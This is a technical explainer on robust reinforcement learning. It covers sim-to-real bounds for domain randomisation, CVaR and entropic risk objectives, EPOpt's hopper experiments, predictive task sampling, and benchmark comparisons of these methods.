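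The proof starts by constructing a policy that experiments to identify its environment. When the candidate environments are clearly different, this policy picks two, goes to the state and action where their predictions differ most, tries that action many times and discards the less likely candidate. It repeats this until one candidate remains, then follows the best policy for that one. If this policy loses at most C in any environment, the trained policy's average loss is also at most C, because training picks the policy with the lowest average loss. The trained policy's losses across the M environments therefore sum to at most MC, and since losses can't be negative, its loss in any one environment is at most MC.

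The same argument works for unequal probabilities. If training draws an environment with probability p, the gap there is at most the average loss divided by p. On the floor where mistakes are recoverable, the average loss is 100 − 98 = 2. Low friction has probability 0.2, so the gap there is at most 2/0.2 = 10, which is exactly what the policy loses. For an environment that came up once in a thousand episodes, the same average loss would give a bound of 2,000, which is more than the policy could possibly lose.

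The bounds need a condition that rules out permanent mistakes. From any state, some policy must be able to reach any other state within D steps on average. Suppose also that any two candidate environments differ noticeably somewhere, in the sense that for some state and action their next-state probabilities differ by at least δ in total. With S states, the gap is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{D\,M^3\log(MH)\,\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4},$$

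which depends on the length of the episode only through logarithms. Without the second condition, the order is

$$D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)},$$

so the loss per step still shrinks roughly as 1/√H. The reason is that environments which are hard to tell apart are also nearly alike. Detecting a difference of size ε takes about 1/ε² observations, and mistaking one environment for the other costs about ε a step. The most harmful difference is therefore about 1/√H, which is too small to detect within the episode and costs about √H in total. Chen and colleagues also prove that this growth is unavoidable. For any policy with memory, some set of M environments contains one where the gap is at least of order √(DMH), provided the set is large enough and the episodes are long enough.

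Both randomisation and memory matter here. Training in only one environment doesn't guarantee that a policy will do well in the others, and a policy without memory can repeat the same mistake at every step, such as always playing A on the slippery floor. On the robot hand, the recurrent network likewise did much better than a network without memory.

The bounds describe how the gap grows but give little information about its size. With ten candidate environments, D = 10, and the unknown constant in the second bound set to 1, that bound exceeds H, and is therefore uninformative, until an episode lasts about 1.7 million steps. At the robot hand's twelve actions a second, that is about 38 hours of handling one block.

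Real randomisation draws friction or mass from a continuous range, so the chance of drawing exactly the real value is zero. For this case, Chen and colleagues assume that the trained policy's return changes smoothly near the real environment, by at most L times the distance. The bound becomes

$$\frac{D\sqrt{d_e\,H\log(H\mathcal N)}}{\nu_\varepsilon}+L\varepsilon .$$

Here d_e and 𝒩 measure how complicated the set of environments is, and ν_ε measures coverage as the probability that training draws an environment within distance ε of the real one. Doubling the ranges of seven uniformly drawn parameters divides ν_ε by 2⁷ = 128 and, if nothing else changes, multiplies the first term by 128. Wider ranges therefore weaken the guarantee even when training is perfect, though they don't necessarily make the policy worse.

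### Permanent mistakes and rare environments

Chen and colleagues show by example why they need their conditions. The agent starts with a choice of M actions, each leading to a place it can never leave. Only one action leads to high reward, and which one depends on the environment. The trained policy can do no better than choose at random, so it misses almost all the reward with probability 1 − 1/M. The falling robot described earlier has the same problem. The paper gives a mechanical arm as a case where the condition holds, since the arm can always move back. The condition fits less well for a drone that can crash or a hand that can drop its block.

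In the other construction, experimenting loses little reward, but average training still doesn't favour it. There are 405 environments, two actions and episodes of 100 steps. The first action gives a reward of 0.5 per step in every environment. The second gives less than 0.25 in 404 of them and 1 in the remaining one. Trying the second action once loses more than 0.25 in the 404 environments and lets the policy gain up to 50 in the other. Averaged over all 405, the gain is about 0.12, less than half the average loss. The policy with the best average therefore never tries the second action, and in the rare environment it gets a total reward of 50 out of a possible 100.

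CVaR wouldn't help here, because the policy that never experiments earns 50 in every environment and experimenting would lower the return in 404 of them. A risk measure applied to returns protects against low returns, but the sim-to-real gap also includes the higher returns a policy could have earned. Drawing the rare environment more often in training would make the experiment worthwhile.

### Fitting the distribution to recorded data

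Recordings of the real system can help a designer put more probability near the real environment. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a method that does this before any policy training. The data are N transitions from the real system, each with a state s, an action a and the next state s′. The method describes the unknown parameters by a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and chooses both to make the recordings as likely as possible:

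$$\max_{\mu,\Sigma}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma)}\big[P_\xi(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)\big].$$

Domain randomisation then proceeds as usual, with the fitted distribution in place of a uniform one.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that, as N grows, μ converges to the real parameters and Σ to zero. The proof assumes that the simulator family includes the real system, that the parameters lie in a known bounded region, and that the simulator's predictions change continuously with them. It also assumes that every recorded transition has some minimum probability under each candidate distribution, and that no other distribution predicts the same transitions as the real parameters. Whether this last assumption holds depends on the recordings, since a robot whose feet never slip produces little information about friction. With incomplete data, the estimate converges only to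 the set of distributions that fit the recordings equally well, and the real friction could be far from the fitted mean.

Fitting the distribution helps because the averaging argument divides by p, the probability that the training distribution gives the real environment. With M equally likely candidates, p is 1/M, so the argument introduces a factor of M. If the fitted distribution gives the real environment probability α, that factor becomes 1/α. With 100 candidates and α = 1/2, it falls from 100 to 2. The square-root bound improves from order √(M³H log(MH)) to √(MH log(MH)), omitting D.

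With unlimited data, the fitted distribution shrinks to a single environment and the method becomes ordinary calibration. Randomisation is useful while data are scarce, but the theorems don't establish how many recordings are enough. In practice, the distribution can also become narrow while its mean is still wrong. Fickinger and colleagues counter this by adding a term to the likelihood that favours wider distributions. In a simulated lifting task with four unknown masses, this reduced the combined error of the estimates from 6.19 to 1.44 kg with 20 recorded trajectories, and from 3.35 to 2.28 kg with 40. This is weak evidence, because the search range for each mass was centred on the true value, so guessing the midpoint would have given zero error. The comparison also doesn't test policies.

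### How fast the loss shrinks in linear systems

For one classic control problem, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, show how performance improves with data. In the linear quadratic regulator, the state x follows

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,$$

where u is the control input and w is random noise. The controller is a fixed matrix K with u = Kx, and the cost is the long-run average of a quadratic penalty on states and inputs. The matrices A and B are unknown. An engineer runs N experiments with random inputs, estimates A and B by least squares, and computes an ellipsoid around the estimate that very probably contains the true values.

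The paper compares three ways to choose K. Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as correct. Robust control minimises the worst loss over the ellipsoid, where the loss for each system is measured relative to the best controller for that system. Domain randomisation draws systems uniformly from the ellipsoid and minimises their average cost.

The main result is that domain randomisation's excess cost, compared with the best controller for the true system, falls as 1/N. Ten times as many experiments leave about a tenth of the excess. The simplest way to see why is to start with certainty equivalence. Write ξ* for the true parameters and e for the estimation error. At e = 0 the controller is optimal, so the cost has no slope there, and for small errors the excess is about

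$$\tfrac12\,e^{\top}He,$$

where H measures how sensitive the cost is to errors in each direction. Estimation errors shrink as 1/√N, so their squares shrink as 1/N. If F is the Fisher information from one experiment, a measure of how precisely the data determine the parameters, the average excess is proportional to tr(HF⁻¹)/N. Earlier work showed that no method can improve on this expression by more than a constant factor.

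Randomisation adds a second term, proportional to the variance of the training distribution in the directions that matter for control. Because the ellipsoid narrows as data accumulate, this term also falls as 1/N and changes only the constant. If an engineer kept the ranges fixed, the term would not shrink and the guarantee would stop improving. Robust control also achieves a 1/N rate, but its bound replaces the trace with the number of parameters times the largest sensitivity. If HF⁻¹ had eigenvalues 10, 1 and 1, the trace would be 12 and the robust-control figure would be 3 × 10 = 30. Fujinami and colleagues suspect that this disadvantage is real but have not proved it.

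Caution matters more when data are scarce. In one of the paper's examples, the state grows by a factor of 1.05 a step without control, but the estimate is 1.01. Control is heavily penalised, so certainty equivalence gives a weak correction of −0.0424. The true state then grows by a factor of 1.0076 a step, and the cost is infinite. If domain randomisation instead draws the factor uniformly between 0.95 and 1.07, any correction weaker than −0.07 leaves part of that range unstable. The chosen correction must therefore be stronger, and the true state is multiplied by less than 0.98 a step. Average training allowed a 20% chance of failure on the slippery floor because failure there lost only 100 points. Here any chance of instability makes the average cost infinite, so minimising the average requires stability across the whole range, as a worst-case objective would.

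The proofs require more data for domain randomisation's guarantee to hold than for certainty equivalence's. In simulations over 500 random seeds, though, both domain randomisation and robust control stabilised a three-dimensional system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence did. With more data, domain randomisation caught up with certainty equivalence while robust control lagged. On a pendulum, which is nonlinear, domain randomisation did better than certainty equivalence with little data and about equally well with more. The controllers in the linear problem have no memory, so the engineer's experiments before deployment provide the information that trying action A provided on the unknown floor.

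### When no simulator matches reality

All these guarantees assume that the real environment belongs to the simulator family. OpenAI's simulated hand, for example, lacked the real hand's tendons. In an appendix, Fickinger and colleagues work out what such a mismatch can cost. Let Δ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the real next-state probabilities and those of the fitted model, measured as total variation distance. With rewards between 0 and 1, their proof gives

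$$\text{real gap}\ \le\ \text{gap in the fitted model}+2H^2\Delta,$$

although the theorem itself is stated with a 4. The square appears because the chance of having left the predicted path grows with every step, and each later reward can suffer for it. For an episode of 100 steps, Δ = 0.001 allows an extra loss of 20 out of 100, and at Δ = 0.005 the bound no longer excludes losing everything. More recordings can reduce Δ only to the error of the best model in the family. The result also treats the fitted model as one environment that averages over the parameters at each step, which differs from the usual practice of drawing them once per episode.

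As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, derive a similar bound for safety. They count unsafe events such as collisions as a cost, discounted by γ, and want to keep it below a limit on the real system. A policy can meet the limit on average over randomised simulators and still exceed it in reality. The real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a penalty,

$$\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\times\text{average mismatch},$$

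where L_C measures how strongly future cost depends on the current state. With γ = 0.99, the mismatch counts 99 times L_C. Unlike Δ, which takes the largest mismatch anywhere, this average covers only the states and actions that the policy reaches in simulation, so a policy can reduce it by staying where the simulators are accurate.

Nobody can measure the mismatch without data from the real system. As and colleagues instead measure how much the randomised simulators' predictions of the next state differ, and add a multiple of that difference to the cost during training. They prove that the resulting policy is safe if the multiple is large enough and the mismatch is limited. The substitution is reasonable when the real system is close to the simulated ones. It works less well for an error that all the simulators share, such as the missing tendons, because their predictions can be similar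 and still be wrong.

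## A simulated hopper trained on all its variations or on the worst tenth

The bounds on average training don't show how much a risk-averse objective would add. Measuring that requires two policies that are trained on the same randomised simulators and differ only in their objective. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) appears to be the first paper to make this comparison in deep reinforcement learning.

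Their hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. It has four body parts and three joints, and the policy chooses the torque at each joint. The reward at each step is the forward speed plus 1 for staying upright, minus a small charge for effort. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and ends early if the hopper falls. A return above 2,500 roughly means that it kept moving forward to the end. For each episode, the simulator drew four properties from normal distributions with the tails cut off:

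| Property | Mean | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso mass | 6.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 to 9.0 |
| Ground friction | 2.0 | 0.25 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Joint damping | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 to 4.0 |
| Joint inertia | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

### How EPOpt learns from the worst episodes

EPOpt, short for Ensemble Policy Optimization, repeats four steps:

1. Draw 240 hoppers from the training distribution.
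2. Run the current policy for one episode on each.
3. Find the return that separates the worst fraction ε of the 240 episodes from the rest.
4. Discard the better episodes and update the policy from the worst ones.

With ε = 1 the policy learns from every episode, which is plain domain randomisation. With ε = 0.1 it learns from only the worst 24, which approximates maximising CVaR at 10%. EPOpt updates the policy with TRPO, a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to higher returns than a baseline and limits how much the policy can change at once. The baseline estimates the expected return from each point in the episode, and EPOpt fits it only to the retained episodes. When Rajeswaran and colleagues removed the baseline, performance under the worst-tenth objective quickly dropped.

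Training ran for 100 iterations at ε = 1, then another 100 at the chosen ε. Starting with a small ε made learning unstable. Bad episodes mostly show a policy what to avoid, and a policy that can't yet hop also needs examples of what works. Every policy trained on randomised hoppers had 48,000 simulated episodes, but the one with ε = 0.1 learned from only 26,400 of them.

### What randomisation and caution each added

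Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the policies on a grid of parameter values. For comparison, they trained a policy on a single hopper with the mean parameters.

| Training | Mean return | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hopper | 1,710 | 1,140 | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1,323 |
| Randomised, ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,060 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 | 3,461 |
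| Randomised, ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,009 | 984 | 1,196 | 1,969 | 3,430 |
| Randomised, ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 665 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,259 | 3,362 |
| Randomised, ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 579 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 | 3,286 |
| Randomised, ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 502 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,841 | 2,939 |

Randomisation alone raised the mean by 1,514 and the tenth percentile by 940. Training on the worst tenth instead of the average then lowered the mean by 161, or 5%, but raised the tenth percentile by another 1,494, about 60% of the total improvement there.

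If a return below 2,500 roughly counts as failure, the policy trained on one hopper failed in more than half of the tests, the plainly randomised policy in between a quarter and a half, and the policy with ε = 0.1 in between 5% and 10%. Compared with plain randomisation, ε = 0.1 helped much less in the very worst cases, raising the fifth percentile only from 1,198 to 1,618. The table does not include the average over the worst tenth, which ε = 0.1 is meant to maximise, but the percentiles imply that it was at most 2,233, well below the 2,848 at the tenth percentile. Reducing ε further to 0.05 lowered the mean return by 174 points and gained almost nothing, perhaps because each update then used only 12 episodes.

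The paper doesn't report the number of training runs behind each row, so differences of one or two hundred points, such as the slightly lower tenth percentile at ε = 0.5 than at ε = 1, could be chance. The rise from 1,354 to 2,848 is less likely to be chance, because the tenth percentile climbs steadily as ε falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

Two features of the experiment probably favoured the cautious policy. The test grid contained as many extreme hoppers as typical ones, whereas training mostly drew hoppers near the mean. Training for average performance on evenly spread parameters might have closed part of the gap. The network also had no memory, so it couldn't infer from earlier steps how heavy the hopper was or how slippery the ground was. As in the unknown-floor example, memory might have reduced the benefit of a risk-averse objective. A later study that retested EPOpt on six control benchmarks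 is a better guide to how general the gain is.

### A mass that training never varied

In another test, Rajeswaran and colleagues fixed the torso mass at 6 during training and randomised only friction, damping and inertia. The policy with ε = 0.1 still worked across a broad range of torso masses, though a narrower one than when training also varied the mass. Varying friction and inertia may have helped because both, like mass, change how the body responds to a given torque.

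This is good evidence that a policy can be robust to changes in a parameter that training did not vary. It does not show that the worst-tenth objective was responsible, because the policy was compared only with one trained on a single hopper. A policy trained with ε = 1 on the same three randomised properties might have done as well. The paper's most striking demonstration has the same problem. Policies trained at a single mass of 3, 6 or 9 fell over at slightly different masses, while the EPOpt policy, which was trained with both randomised masses and the worst-tenth objective, succeeded at almost all of them.

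### CVaR as a reweighting of environments

Learning from only the worst tenth of episodes amounts to training on a distribution in which bad episodes are more common. An alternative formula for CVaR, its dual form, makes this exact. Suppose there are n equally likely environments, and the current policy's average returns in them are R₁ to Rₙ. Multiply the probability of each environment by a weight wᵢ. The weights can't be negative, they must average 1 so that the new probabilities add up to one, and none may exceed 1/ε. CVaR is the lowest average return that such weights can produce:

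$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(R)=\min_{w}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iR_i,\qquad 0\le w_i\le\frac1\varepsilon,\qquad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i=1.$$

Moving probability from an environment with a higher return to one with a lower return always reduces the average. The average is therefore lowest when the worst environment gets as much probability as the cap allows, then the second worst, and so on. Each can get at most 1/(εn), so εn environments use up all the probability. These are the worst fraction ε, all equally likely, and their average return is the CVaR. If εn is not a whole number, the last environment included gets whatever probability remains.

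The ten returns from earlier (100, 300, 400, 400, 500, 500, 500, 600, 600, 600) can stand for the average returns in ten equally likely environments. At ε = 0.2 the largest possible weight is 5, so an environment's probability can rise from 10% to 50%. The two worst environments get a probability of 50% each, and the average return is 200. At ε = 0.25 the largest possible weight is 4. The two worst environments get 40% each, one with a return of 400 gets the remaining 20%, and the average return is 40 + 120 + 80 = 240. At ε = 1 no weight can exceed 1, so every weight equals 1 and the training distribution doesn't change.

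The same argument applies to luck within a single environment. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proves a version for costs, in which weights multiply the probabilities of random events at each step. The product of these weights over an episode may not exceed 1/ε. Suppose a gust has a 10% chance of hitting the drone at each step, and ε = 0.2, so the limit is 5. The reweighting can raise that chance to 50% at one step, but if the gust strikes, the product reaches the limit and later chances in that episode can't be raised. Or it can raise the chance to about 22% at each of two steps, because 2.24 × 2.24 is about 5. A policy with a high CVaR in one environment therefore also does well on average in nearby environments where gusts are somewhat more common. This may partly explain why caution learned at one pole length carried over to others. It also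 means that a risk-averse objective has nothing to reweight in a simulator without randomness, so some methods add artificial disturbances during training.

### The entropic measure as a reweighting with a penalty

The entropic risk measure has a similar dual form, but with a charge for changing the distribution in place of a cap on the weights. Write λ = −β, so that a positive λ is risk-averse, and let P be the original training distribution. Then

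$$-\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb E_P\big[e^{-\lambda R}\big]=\min_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb E_Q[R]+\frac1\lambda D(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}.$$

The relative entropy D(Q‖P) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) measures how far the new distribution Q is from P. It is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. *InFlow* (2026), a paper on planning energy storage, gives the formula for general distributions and the Q that attains the minimum, which has probabilities proportional to pᵢe^{−λRᵢ}. For a finite list of environments the proof takes one line. Call this distribution Q*, write Z for the average of e^{−λR} under P, and substitute:

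$$\mathbb E_Q[R]+\frac1\lambda D(Q\,\|\,P)=-\frac1\lambda\log Z+\frac1\lambda D(Q\,\|\,Q^*).$$

The last term can't be negative and is zero only when Q = Q*, so the minimum is −(1/λ) log Z, which is the entropic measure.

For the ten returns, the two measures give these probabilities:

| Return in the environment | Original | CVaR, worst 20% | Entropic, β = −0.002 | Entropic, β = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
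| 100 | 10% | 50% | 19.2% | 76.3% |
| 300 | 10% | 50% | 12.8% | 10.3% |
| 400 (each of two) | 10% | 0 | 10.5% | 3.8% |
| 500 (each of three) | 10% | 0 | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| 600 (each of three) | 10% | 0 | 7.0% | 0.5% |

With β = −0.002, the reweighted average is 398 and the penalty is 27, which add up to the 425 found before. The shift is mild, and good environments remain in the mixture. With β = −0.01, three quarters of the probability moves to a single environment. CVaR at 20% would not allow this because it caps the weight on each environment, whereas the entropic measure lets an environment dominate if its return is low enough. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, places the two measures in general families. Coherent risk measures, such as CVaR, equal the lowest average over a set of distributions. Concave risk measures, a broader class that includes the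 entropic one, equal the lowest penalised average.

The entropic measure also has a computational advantage. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of optimisation against the worst of many distributions, reports that it is the only relevant risk measure besides the average that both depends only on the distribution of outcomes and can be evaluated in stages, working backwards from the latest events. Staged evaluation suits gusts, which arrive one after another, but it does not remove the obstacle to dynamic programming when the policy faces an unknown friction that stays constant throughout the episode.

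### What reweighting cannot reach

Risk-averse training therefore changes the training distribution. The change depends on the current policy, whereas a designer's change is fixed in advance. When the policy improves on heavy hoppers, their weight in training falls and that of the next-worst hoppers rises. But the weights only multiply existing probabilities. In the hopper experiment no torso weighs more than 9, so a torso of 10 has probability zero for every ε and every β. The formula in *InFlow* has the same restriction, since it allows Q to give probability only where P does. Even the worst-case objective, which is the limit of both measures, covers only the environments that training can draw.

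Rare environments pose a milder version of the same problem. At ε = 0.1, an environment that makes up one in a thousand of the training draws can make up at most one in a hundred of the worst tenth used for training. In a batch of 240 draws, it will be missing altogether 79% of the time.

Data from the target environment can shift the training distribution toward the target's parameters, which training on the worst tenth can't do. In one test, Rajeswaran and colleagues placed the target hopper far from the bulk of the training distribution. After each episode on the target, they reweighted the parameters by how well they fit the recorded motion, then trained again. Five episodes were enough to reach a return above 2,500 and 11 to find a good policy, compared with more than 20,000 for ordinary training from scratch on the target. Reweighting also starts from existing probabilities, and they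 report that it works poorly when the initial distribution gives the true parameters very little probability. They avoided this problem in the test by drawing candidate parameters uniformly.

A learned simulator can make the two approaches harder to tell apart. In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) train in one environment with fixed physics. Their method fits a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a complete episode through many small corrections, and pushes each correction towards lower returns. The pushes are small enough to keep the weight on any episode below 1/ε. The policy then learns from the generated episodes, some of which the real simulator might never produce.

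The most informative comparison is with PolyGRAD, which uses the same kind of generator but no pushes. On the unchanged hopper, the cautious version scored 3,280 and PolyGRAD 3,347, a difference within the margin of error. On an unchanged two-legged walker, the cautious version scored 4,358 and PolyGRAD 3,489. When Foffano and colleagues changed masses, friction or gravity, the cautious version did better in most of their tests, but its performance dropped in some of the most extreme ones. They suspect that the generator rarely produces episodes relevant to such physics because it learned from the original environment. The cautious version also beat PPO with domain randomisation, but that comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of caution, since PPO does not learn from generated episodes.

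### Hard environments, bad luck and clumsy actions

EPOpt's stated objective averages each hopper's return over the chance variation between episodes, then takes the worst fraction of hoppers. The algorithm, however, ranks single episodes, so a return can be among the worst 24 because the hopper was difficult or because an episode on an easy hopper went badly. For the drone policies A and B from earlier, the stated objective at ε = 0.2 rates B above A, but ranking single episodes doesn't distinguish them.

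The dual form shows that this error trains the policy to be more cautious than intended. Weighting whole environments is a special case of weighting episodes, in which all episodes from the same environment get the same weight. Ranking single episodes allows more choices of weights, so the minimum can only be equal or lower. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) proves that CVaR of the total return corresponds to one budget shared between two reweightings, one of the belief about which environment the agent is in and one of the random events inside it. Averaging ten episodes per hopper would reduce the effect of luck but take 2,400 episodes per iteration. This was probably unnecessary for the hopper, because luck in the tests came only from the starting conditions, and for the policy with ε = 0.1 the tenth percentile on each hopper was close to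 that hopper's average.

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that the agent's own actions can also cause low returns. Their example is a maze with a reward of 16 at the target and a penalty of 1 per step, for up to 32 steps. In 20% of episodes, a guard stands on the short path and demands a payment that averages 32. The short path gives the best average return, while a longer path that avoids the guard gives the best CVaR at 5%. But early in training, 90% of episodes reach neither the guard nor the target, and these all have the same low return. The worst 5% are then all failures of this kind, so the gradient is zero, and the rare episodes that find the long path are among the discarded 95%.

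Greenberg and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to escape this trap by chance. If a quarter of episodes share the lowest return, the objective uses the worst 5%, and each batch has 400 episodes, the probability of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million. They propose two remedies. The first starts with the average over all episodes and gradually lowers the risk level, much as EPOpt starts with ε = 1. The second separates the choice of environments from the choice of episodes. A sampler learns which conditions, such as a guard on the path, lead to low returns and draws them more often. The policy can then learn from both good and bad actions under those conditions.

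The method weights episodes to correct for the altered sampling, which keeps the objective unchanged. If the sampler places a guard in 60% of episodes instead of the true 20%, episodes with a guard count one third as much and those without count twice as much. Ideal sampling from the worst fraction ε would reduce the variance of the gradient estimate by a factor of at least 1/ε, which makes up for the loss from discarding episodes. In the maze, a driving task and a server-allocation task, the combined method learned faster than standard CVaR training and reached higher returns, both on average and in the worst cases. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (2023) applies the same kind of sampler to CVaR across whole tasks, so that one unlucky episode no longer makes a task count as hard.

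*Return Capping* keeps the sampling as it is and makes use of every episode. It relies on another standard formula for CVaR, which Chow and colleagues also give for costs. For returns it becomes

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(R)=\max_y\Big\{\Big(1-\frac1\varepsilon\Big)y+\frac1\varepsilon\,\mathbb E\big[\min(R,y)\big]\Big\}.$$

For a fixed y, the policy only has to maximise the average return, with each return capped at y. With the ten returns, ε = 0.2 and y = 300, the capped average is 280 and the formula gives −1,200 + 1,400 = 200, the correct value. An episode that earns 600 counts as 300, so the policy can still learn from it how to avoid a bad outcome.

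### Predicting which environments are risky

All these methods identify hard environments by running the policy in them, which wastes computation when most of the results go unused. In *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) use results from earlier iterations to train a small network that predicts the policy's return from the environment's parameters. The network scores a pool of candidate environments, and the simulator runs only those with low predicted returns or uncertain predictions.

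Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, published an improved predictor in October 2026. The earlier one learns how hard environments were for the previous policy, but the selection concerns the policy after its next update. The new predictor receives the latest batch of environments and returns and predicts the returns in the following batch. Each iteration works as follows:

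1. Draw 30 candidate environments from the training distribution.
2. Predict the next policy's return in each.
3. Keep the 20 with the lowest predictions and simulate only those.
4. Update the policy from the results, and use them to train the predictor.

The predictor trains on the last three batches, with less weight on older ones, and needs no extra simulation. Its estimates depend only on the environment's parameters and the recent results, so they smooth out some of the luck in individual episodes, which EPOpt's ranking does not do.

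Wen and colleagues tested the method with domain randomisation on the moon landing with varied engine strength and on a simulated version of the robot arm, both of which were also used in work on active domain randomisation. The table gives average returns over the worst half and the worst tenth of environments, with standard errors over ten training runs for the worst tenth.

| Sampling of environments | Landing, worst 50% | Landing, worst 10% | Arm, worst 50% | Arm, worst 10% |
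|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 243.0 | 185.5 ± 30.4 | 83.8 | 70.1 ± 1.4 |
| Simulate first, favour the worst | 184.2 | 96.8 ± 36.6 | 85.3 | 72.9 ± 1.0 |
| Earlier predictor | 268.5 | 251.8 ± 4.1 | 84.7 | 75.7 ± 1.1 |
| New predictor | 285.3 | 265.8 ± 2.1 | 86.5 | 78.3 ± 0.7 |

On the landing task, the new predictor improved results in the worst tenth by 43% over uniform sampling. A run took about 3 hours, the same as with uniform sampling, while the method that simulates first took 4.2 hours. Most of the improvement over the earlier predictor came from looking one update ahead. The earlier predictor still did worse when given the same three batches of history, and a simpler network with the look-ahead also beat it.

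On the landing task, the approach closest to EPOpt, which simulates first and then favours the worst environments, did much worse than not selecting at all. Wang and colleagues, who found the same pattern, attribute it to frequent sampling of unsolvable environments. Engine strengths in their experiment went down to 4, and active domain randomisation had already failed on a range that started at 6. But the new predictor's policy averaged 266 in its worst tenth of environments, not far below its 285 for the worst half, so few of those environments can have been impossible. More likely, many were too hard for the policy early in training, and concentrating on them left too few successful landings to learn from. Keeping 20 of 30 candidates is a mild selection that leaves many easier environments in the batch.

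Predictions of difficulty can be wrong. In Wang and colleagues' landing experiment, their correlation with actual difficulty peaked above 0.6 and then settled near 0.3. Wen and colleagues warn that their predictor may be less reliable after abrupt policy changes, with very noisy rewards, or in parts of the parameter range that recent batches hardly covered. The candidates also still come from the training distribution. When Wang and colleagues tested landings with engine strengths between 1 and 4, lower than any used in training, every method performed poorly, although the policy trained with predicted sampling did best.

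## Six control benchmarks on which worst-case training was tested again

EPOpt's designers produced the hopper results. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested EPOpt independently on six simulated control tasks. They compared it with two ordinary learning algorithms, A2C and PPO, and with RL², which trains a policy with memory to adapt to the environment it is in.

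### Fixed, random and extreme environments

| Task | Goal | Varied properties | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Keep a pole upright for 195 of 200 steps | Push force, pole length, pole mass | Discrete |
| Mountain car | Reach a hilltop within 110 steps | Push force, car mass | Discrete |
| Acrobot, a two-link pendulum | Swing the tip to a set height within 80 steps | Length, mass, moment of inertia | Discrete |
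| Pendulum | Stay within 60 degrees of vertical for the last 100 of 200 steps | Length, mass | Continuous |
| Half-cheetah, a two-legged runner | Travel 20 metres | Motor power, torso density, friction | Continuous |
| Hopper | Travel 20 metres | Motor power, torso density, friction | Continuous |

A policy with discrete actions picks from a short list of options, such as pushing left or right, while a policy with continuous actions sets the size of a force.

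Each task had three versions. The fixed version kept the default parameters, and the random version drew each parameter uniformly from a range around its default. The extreme version drew every parameter from just outside that range. The hopper's motor power, for example, was 0.75 in the fixed version, 0.60 to 0.90 in the random one, and either 0.40 to 0.60 or 0.90 to 1.10 in the extreme one.

Packer and colleagues trained every method on each version for 15,000 episodes and tested it on all three. They condensed the success rates into three scores:

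- Default: trained and tested on the fixed version.
- Interpolation: trained and tested on the random version.
- Extrapolation: the geometric mean of three success rates, for policies trained on fixed and tested on random, trained on fixed and tested on extreme, and trained on random and tested on extreme.

A single low success rate lowers a geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. Rates of 80%, 50% and 10%, for example, have a geometric mean of 34% and an ordinary average of 47%. If any rate is zero, the geometric mean is zero.

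The interpolation score allows a comparison of average and worst-tenth training over randomised parameters. The extrapolation score is harder to use for this comparison because two of its three parts come from policies trained in a single environment, where the worst tenth of episodes that EPOpt selects differ from the rest only by chance. The paper does not report the third part separately.

### What EPOpt added

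The table gives average success rates over the six tasks, in percent, with standard deviations over five repetitions. Unlike the feed-forward network, the recurrent network has memory.

| Method | Network | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Feed-forward | 78.1 ± 6.1 | 76.6 ± 1.5 | 63.7 ± 2.1 |
| A2C | Recurrent | 81.3 ± 3.5 | 72.2 ± 3.0 | 60.8 ± 2.8 |
| PPO | Feed-forward | 78.2 ± 1.5 | 70.6 ± 6.7 | 48.4 ± 3.2 |
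| PPO | Recurrent | 26.5 ± 9.7 | 41.0 ± 6.6 | 21.6 ± 10.1 |
| EPOpt with A2C | Feed-forward | 2.5 ± 2.9 | 7.7 ± 0.6 | 2.4 ± 1.6 |
| EPOpt with A2C | Recurrent | 9.9 ± 1.1 | 20.9 ± 1.4 | 5.4 ± 0.2 |
| EPOpt with PPO | Feed-forward | 85.4 ± 8.1 | 85.2 ± 6.6 | 59.3 ± 5.8 |
| EPOpt with PPO | Recurrent | 5.5 ± 5.7 | 15.4 ± 3.9 | 10.0 ± 7.4 |
| RL² with A2C | Recurrent | 45.8 ± 6.7 | 46.3 ± 4.7 | 33.5 ± 4.6 |
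| RL² with PPO | Recurrent | 22.2 ± 4.5 | 29.9 ± 9.0 | 21.4 ± 4.4 |

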